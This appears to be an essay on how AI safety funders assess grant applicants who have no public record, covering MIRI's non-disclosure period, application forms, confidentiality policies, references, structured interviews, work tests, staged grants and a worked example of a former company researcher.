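MIRI was in an unusually good position to keep its research secret. It had been writing publicly about the dangers of AI since at least 2001, and its main funder already knew its leaders well. Its senior staff had put far more time into the 2016 review than non-profits usually spend on a funder's questions. Few individuals can offer a funder all of this, or expect as much attention in return. If Open Philanthropy had spent Dewey's hours in proportion to the money, an applicant for $40,000 would have received eight hours of his time and none from the twelve other reviewers.

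MIRI's grants therefore show that an organisation can keep a funder's confidence for more than a year after it stops publishing most of its work, but not how a funder would treat someone who had never published. A funder assessing that person would be closer to the position of the donors who told MIRI that they no longer had enough information. Larks thought that new organisations should get more of their funding from people who know them closely and turn to less expert donors once they have a record. An individual who followed this advice would at first depend on acquaintances for funding.

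MIRI's recent fundraising success does not show how funders assess secret research. Since 2023 MIRI has put policy work and public communication ahead of research, so donors could read or watch much of what they were paying for. A fundraiser in December 2025 brought in about $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million (MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026)).

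MIRI's junior researchers were the people most like an unknown applicant. Some of those who had worked on the secret programme left when it wound down in 2020. They could point to a published policy to explain why they had no papers, which many company engineers cannot do. In the disclosure model, that proof would raise their rating, but only to the average for people who cannot publish. A new employer also knew that the programme had largely failed, but could not tell from that whether a particular engineer's work on it had been excellent. Colleagues such as Hubinger and Abram Demski, who had kept publishing, could show papers and posts from the same years.

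MIRI itself used more than writing to judge strangers. It found most of its recruits at four-and-a-half-day workshops, where its staff could meet them in person, and it gave at least one new researcher a six-month trial.

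## How funders assess people whose work is not public

Funders can look for other evidence when an applicant has no public record, but gathering most of it takes longer than reading a blog post. MIRI could get to know a recruit over a four-and-a-half-day workshop, while a grantmaker usually has a short form, a CV and perhaps a phone call.

### The half-hour an application gets

A grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving guessed in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. The grantmaker thought they would probably direct $1 billion this year, an average of $17 million to $33 million each. While at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker regularly saw proposals that might have deserved money turned down or left in the queue because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

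In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, another grantmaker describes everyone in the job as extremely busy. Most grantmakers do not spend long on any one grant, and this one thinks they shouldn't. The same grantmaker says funders usually reject projects because of the people involved or their fit with the project. A short form can describe a project quite well, but it has little room for evidence about a person, so evaluators look for that elsewhere.

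Suppose an evaluator has 150 hours for 300 applications, or half an hour each. She can read one of an applicant's posts in 20 minutes. For an applicant with no public record, she might need two hours to reach two referees and hold a short interview, which is the time allotted to four applications. She will probably not spend that time unless the application looks exceptional. As a result, she may reject nearly all applicants without public work, even if she thinks no less of such researchers in general.

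Hiring more grantmakers would help, but perhaps less than it seems. In *Closing the LTFF*, the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing head doubts that a shortage of evaluators' time is the biggest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He cares more about the field's ability to notice underrated considerations. His fund relied largely on people who worked mainly in research, policy or running organisations and spent little time on grants. These evaluators can quickly recognise good work in an unfamiliar form, but they are also more likely to know the applicant already.

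Coefficient Giving has moved staff time away from reading applications. According to its *Request for Proposals*, it closed its call for AI governance projects in January 2026 so that it could do more searching itself. The head of its AI governance team wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that it wanted to hire recruiters to headhunt people for new projects. Headhunters only consider people whose names have already reached them, so they never have to decide what a missing public record means.

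### What the forms ask for

The table shows how Coefficient Giving and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) begin their assessments. The details come from the governance call, Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* and *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical research, and AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

| Programme | First form | What follows |
|---|---|---|
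| Coefficient Giving, technical safety (closed 2025) | 300 words | More detail on plans and budget, and a short video call for small grants |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance (closed January 2026) | About an hour's work | A full proposal taking 2 to 6 hours, then an investigation |
| Coefficient Giving, career transitions (open) | A 250-word proposal, a 250-word personal statement, a budget, a two-page CV, any university transcripts and a few questions | Sometimes a brief interview |
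| AISI's Alignment Project (2025 round) | Statements of up to 500, 500 and 200 words, and a list of past outputs | Four weeks improving the application with an assigned researcher, then a panel |

Short forms save time for applicants too, and they spare second-language authors a lot of writing. But an applicant with a public record can link the evaluator to 30 pages of evidence, while one who cannot write publicly has only the 300 words on the form.

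Coefficient Giving considered applicants' track records from the first stage of its governance call. For research projects, it preferred leaders who had already produced good research. It would consider others if the project was especially promising and well defined, and suggested that they name expert advisers. AISI asked for the five most relevant past outputs of the applicant and her collaborators, and counted patents and products as well as papers, so an engineer with no publications could list a safeguard she had helped to build. But AISI accepted applications only through a university, non-profit or company, so someone who had just left her job first had to find a host organisation.

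The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-Process, which Lightcone Commons has adopted. Each evaluator ranks the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. An applicant whose work is not public can do well if just one evaluator knows her work and a donor trusts that evaluator. The fund also has a committee that makes grants without receiving applications, according to Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities.

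Manifund, a funding platform, gives selected people, called regrantors, budgets to award on their own judgement. Regrantors don't need to persuade a committee, so they can back someone whose private work they know. But Manifund posts proposals on a public website, which makes it a poor fit for researchers who need to keep their work confidential.

### Who reads an application, and who hears about the grant

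Applicants whose work is confidential need to know who will read their applications. Coefficient Giving asked applicants to its governance call whether it could show their materials to more than 20 other donors. Mousa, a programme officer there, explained that in a 2026 call on AI futures it might instead share promising applications unless the applicant objected. Applicants to the governance and career programmes also agree that outside advisers may read what they send.

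The partners in AISI's Alignment Project include Anthropic, and each funder in the coalition may review and score full applications. A former OpenAI researcher who applies could therefore be describing her plans to a competitor of her old employer.

Funders outside AI safety can be blunter. The Gates Foundation tells applicants to assume that it will keep nothing confidential.

According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient Giving publishes basic information about its grants by default, and institutions can ask to see the text first. Its *Privacy Policy*, updated in July 2026, allows exceptions where publication could create safety risks, such as for people working in sensitive political or legal environments. It is unclear whether a biosecurity project would qualify. When it was called Open Philanthropy, the funder said it would fund an outstanding project that it could not discuss,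 but that it set a high bar for such grants. In effect, it favored public work, as Larks wanted MIRI's donors to do.

Smaller funds have offered more privacy. EA Funds said in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime* that it could make anonymous grants without public reporting. According to Lundin, the Transformative AI Fund will leave a grant out of its public database and count it only in totals if the fund and the grantee agree that the work needs privacy. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, reports on its private funds only to donors so it can support confidential projects.

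A grant from a respected funder is a credential, but if the grant is anonymous, the next evaluator cannot find any record of it. Funders could offset this disadvantage by confirming the grant privately when the grantee asks.

Keeping a grant off a website does not protect dangerous details in the application. From their published guidance, the four programmes in the table appear to have no separate channel for hazardous material, so applicants should leave it out and say that they have done so. Biosecurity researchers now have fewer places to apply this way, because the Transformative AI Fund supports biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI.

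### References and vouching

Barnes, a grantmaker who has written advice for applicants, often contacts references and finds claims hard to verify without them. He also prefers applicants to admit that they have no track record in a new area rather than list irrelevant achievements. This is encouraging for applicants who cannot write publicly, since they can say plainly why they have no public work.

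A call to a referee takes perhaps half an hour, plus the time to arrange it. Calls help company researchers most, because evaluators know many of their colleagues. They help less when the evaluator has never heard of the referees, which is often the case for officials and for researchers in countries where the funder knows nobody.

References can be unreliable because applicants choose referees who like them, and referees bound by confidentiality tend to offer vague praise. An evaluator can partly get round both problems by asking how the applicant behaved and how they compare with others, instead of what they achieved. A former manager can say how many of the 15 engineers she has supervised she would rehire before this one, or what the applicant did after making a mistake that a colleague found. Neither answer reveals what the team was building. The evaluator can also ask for a referee who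 has disagreed with the applicant.

A recommendation is stronger evidence when the recommender has something to lose. If a funder records who recommended whom and checks the results two years later, careless recommenders lose credibility. Few funders are likely to have enough cases to score recommenders precisely, but a rough list would still show whose recommendations often turn out badly.

### From people who post to people who are known

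Relying on references shifts the advantage from people who write publicly to people who know someone the funder trusts. A student in Nairobi with no contacts could publish a good post tonight, but she would have no one to vouch for her.

Suppose 100 silent researchers are all as able as the one in the noisy-signal model who had a 7% chance of a grant. If people the funder trusts know 30 of them, and their recommendation raises the chance to 60%, the funder supports about 23 of the 100 instead of 7. All 16 extra grants go to people with connections. If the budget is fixed, 16 other applicants lose their grants, and some of them may have had a good public record but no connections in the field.

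AI safety funders and the researchers they fund are already closely connected. Coefficient Giving made an early $250,000 grant to the programme that became MATS. Its technical safety team, which awarded more than $150 million in 2025, has since invited MATS fellows to help investigate grants, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*. This is a sensible way to find evaluators who understand the research, but it means that MATS fellows may assess applicants from their own programme.

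Coefficient Giving accepts in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that its investigators often have close ties to grantees. Investigators must list close friends, former employers, mentors and others whose interests may overlap with their work. The organisation's lawyers can then bring in an independent reviewer, remove the investigator from the case, or have the investigator tell the people who approve the grant about the relationship.

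Outsiders can rarely check how well these assessments work. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing staff members' relationships with grantees by default in August 2017, partly to protect their privacy. *COI policies for grantmakers* quotes an unnamed programme with more relaxed rules, which lets evaluators propose funding for friends, colleagues "and even yourself" if they flag the conflict.

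Connections can also count against an applicant. One critic of Open Philanthropy wrote on LessWrong that METR and another research group mostly avoided its money to minimise conflicts of interest.

An advocate for AI regulation who used to run grant competitions for homelessness services has proposed a different remedy, a written scoring system. In those competitions, independent judges scored each application against published criteria. For example, a programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many homes as it had promised. The advocate argues that the main AI safety funders judge applications informally, and that written scoring would make favouritism harder because an evaluator who wanted to help a friend would have to lie about specific facts.

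I think written criteria would solve only part of the problem. They would make it easier to notice when an evaluator had given a friend a generous score. But good ideas are hard to count, so a funder in a hurry would be tempted to award points for publications instead. Researchers who cannot write publicly would then face the same bias in a more official form. To avoid this, the criteria would have to accept other evidence of the same ability, as AISI does when it counts products.

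Excluding everyone who knows an applicant from her assessment wastes information, since in a small field the person who knows her best is often her friend. A funder could instead take a written statement from the investigator who knows her and have someone else make the decision, much as courts let friends testify but not serve on the jury. When nobody knows the applicant, the funder needs other ways to assess her.

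### Private documents and confidential review

The simplest method is to ask for unpublished work. A researcher whose first language isn't English may have a good paper in Portuguese, which an evaluator can read in machine translation. A biosecurity researcher may have a memo that is safe to show one careful reader but not to publish online. Company researchers and officials usually have nothing they can send, because their documents belong to an employer or a government.

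An evaluator who understands the subject can read a draft in about an hour. Otherwise, she needs an expert to review it confidentially, as Open Philanthropy arranged for one of MIRI's results. Such a review might take several hours, and in a small field the expert may be a friend or competitor of the applicant.

AISI's guidance describes a cheaper arrangement that could also help funders assess these applicants. A research sponsor works with each shortlisted applicant for four weeks before an independent panel decides. The sponsor sees how the applicant responds to criticism, which a finished paper does not show. AISI designed this to improve proposals and keeps sponsors off the panel, so a funder using it for assessment would have to ask the sponsor for a report.

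A funder should also ask who owns an applicant's document before anyone opens it. If she had no right to share it, the funder may end up in a dispute with her former employer.

### Interviews and work tests

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well selection methods predict job performance. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) combined earlier reviews and concluded that many of the usual figures were too high. They found that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers, predicted performance best. A commonly cited figure for reference checks comes from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter.

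A correlation of 0 means a method predicts nothing, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The last column converts each correlation into a chance, assuming that scores and performance follow a normal distribution. A coin toss would give 50%.

| Method | Correlation with job performance | Chance that someone who scores above the median performs above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
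| Work sample test | 0.33 | 61% |
| Reference check (1998 estimate) | 0.26 | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |

All four are weak on their own. Using both an interview and a work test would raise the correlation to about 0.53 and the chance to 68% if their results were unrelated, but in practice they overlap, so the gain is smaller. Most of the studies behind these figures cover ordinary jobs, where supervisors rate performance. The figures may not apply to research, where one good idea can matter more than a year of reliable work. The figure for references comes from assessors who mostly did not know the referees. The people MATS interviewed put most trust in people they knew, and nobody seems to have measured how well that works.

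The evidence suggests that funders should plan their interviews. An informal chat probably predicts performance less well than prepared questions, and it favours fluent, confident speakers. An evaluator could send every applicant two published papers a day ahead, then ask which result they trust less and how they would check it. This takes about an hour, including scoring. It works for company researchers, officials and virologists because nobody has to mention secret work. Applicants interviewing in a second language could answer in writing.

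In a work test, the applicant does a small piece of the proposed work. For example, the funder might give her a dataset and ask her to find out why an AI model's safety filter misses certain requests. Paying her $100 an hour for eight hours would cost $800, and an expert might need an hour or two to mark the result. That is little compared with a $100,000 grant, but testing every applicant would be expensive. Employers in the field use work tests widely, but Coefficient Giving and AISI do not list them among the steps described above.

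Work tests have problems of their own:

- An AI model may do much of the task, so the evaluator needs to ask the applicant afterwards why she made particular choices.
- A strict time limit penalises people who read English slowly. The funder can set a generous deadline and pay a fixed fee.
- People who still have a job may not be free to take part. US officials cannot accept outside pay for writing related to their duties, and many company contracts restrict other work.
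- The funder chooses the question. A test shows whether someone can solve a problem, but an independent researcher also has to find one worth solving.

### Small grants first

A funder can use a small first grant to test whether an applicant can choose a good problem. The funder pays for a few months, looks at the work and decides whether to continue. Coefficient Giving does something like this with organisations. It typically starts with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years and may offer more when it has seen results. Its *Grantmaking Process* adds that investigators commonly ask for updates every six months and that a renewal focuses on progress since the previous grant.

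Paying a grant in stages can make it worthwhile when paying it all at once would not be. Suppose an applicant with no public work asks for $100,000 for a year. Her work will be worth $200,000 to the funder if she is excellent and nothing if she isn't, and the funder thinks she has a 30% chance of being excellent. A full grant is worth 0.3 × $200,000 = $60,000 on average, so the funder would lose an average of $40,000 and should refuse. If it instead pays $25,000 for the first three months and the rest only if she proves excellent, its average cost falls to $25,000 + 0.3 × $75,000 = $47,500. The average benefit is still $60,000, so the funder gains an average of $12,500.

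This assumes that three months is enough to tell whether someone is excellent. If the funder misjudges one in five excellent people and one in five of the others, it will drop some excellent people early and keep paying some weak ones, losing about $2,500 on average. It needs to be right about 83% of the time to break even.

Small grants suit applied projects better than deep ones, because a researcher who expects to be judged in March will choose something she can finish by March. Small grants are also hard on people who would have to leave a secure job, or one their visa depends on, for three months' funding. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears after researchers report on milestones, which protects the funder but requires the host organisation to cover the costs first.

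The Long-Term Future Fund warned in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* that people who used its fast-track form were less likely to be funded. Applicants in a hurry may be weaker, but a funder with less time or information is also less able to take a risk on someone it doesn't know.

### A letter from the employer

If an employer confirms that a researcher could not publish, an evaluator's estimate of her rises to the average for people in that position. A detailed letter could raise it above the estimate for a colleague with the same job title. For example, the employer could write that she led a team of three, that she wrote a particular section of a public system card, or that two of her papers passed internal scientific review before the company withheld them.

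The letter takes a few minutes of the evaluator's time and rather more of the employer's, because a manager has to write it and a lawyer has to check it. They do this to help someone who is leaving, perhaps to work for a critic of the company. Many employers will confirm only dates and a job title. Officials can at least point to published job titles and grades, but biosecurity researchers who withheld work on their own judgement cannot cite an employer's decision.

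Companies could make most such letters unnecessary by naming the people who contributed to each part of a system card. This would take little effort, although it would show competitors whom to recruit.

### A year's funding for a former company researcher

In this invented case, a researcher spent three years at an AI company testing the filters meant to stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, and published nothing. She has left and wants $120,000 to spend a year studying why such filters fail during long tasks.

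Coefficient Giving's career programme would be a natural place to apply for part of the funding. Its examples of suitable applicants include a former senior engineer at an AI company who wants six months of independent study. It may turn her down if she has equivalent support elsewhere. The full amount is within the Transformative AI Fund's usual range. AISI's 2025 rules would have required her to have a host organisation.

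What she may lawfully say depends on her contract, and she should have a lawyer read it. Under an ordinary confidentiality clause, she can normally give her job title, dates and general duties, and say that she worked on safeguards the company has described in public. She may not reveal how the filters work, how often they failed or what she learned about unreleased models. Knowing that a method doesn't work can also be a trade secret, so she can't safely write that she has ruled out the obvious approach.

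A researcher who may not share her work with outsiders cannot share it with a funder either, even in an application marked "confidential". She has to justify the project from public evidence, such as papers reporting that AI models' filters weaken over long conversations. This may make her case look weaker than it is, and the evaluator should keep that in mind.

| Method | What the evaluator could learn | What limits it |
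|---|---|---|
| Letter from the company | She held the job, and a rule kept her from publishing | The company may confirm only dates |
| References | How she compares with colleagues and handles mistakes | Referees cannot describe her results |
| Private documents | Her new research plan, or a side project she owns | Her best work belongs to the company |
| Confidential review | An expert's opinion of the plan | The expert cannot see the evidence she has left out |
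| Structured interview | How she reasons about a published attack on filters | She must avoid comparisons with her old employer's filters |
| Paid work test | Whether she can find weaknesses in a freely available model's filter | She cannot use her old tools or code |
| Three-month grant | Whether she can choose and finish her own project | She no longer has the company's computers and colleagues |

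An evaluator would not need all seven. She could read the form and letter in half an hour, then call two referees. One of them has also left the company and can speak more freely about how the applicant works, if not about the results. If the referees' answers were good, she could interview the applicant for an hour and set the work test. By then she would have spent four or five hours, which is much longer than it takes to read a blog post but reasonable for a $120,000 decision.

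If the grantmaker once worked at the same company as the researcher, or knows one of the referees well, she should tell whoever approves the grant. If she is still unsure, she could offer $30,000 for three months and agree with the researcher in advance on what would count as a good result. For a project on cyberattacks, a short public summary and a private demonstration to an expert might be safer than a paper, and the summary would be the first entry in the researcher's public record.
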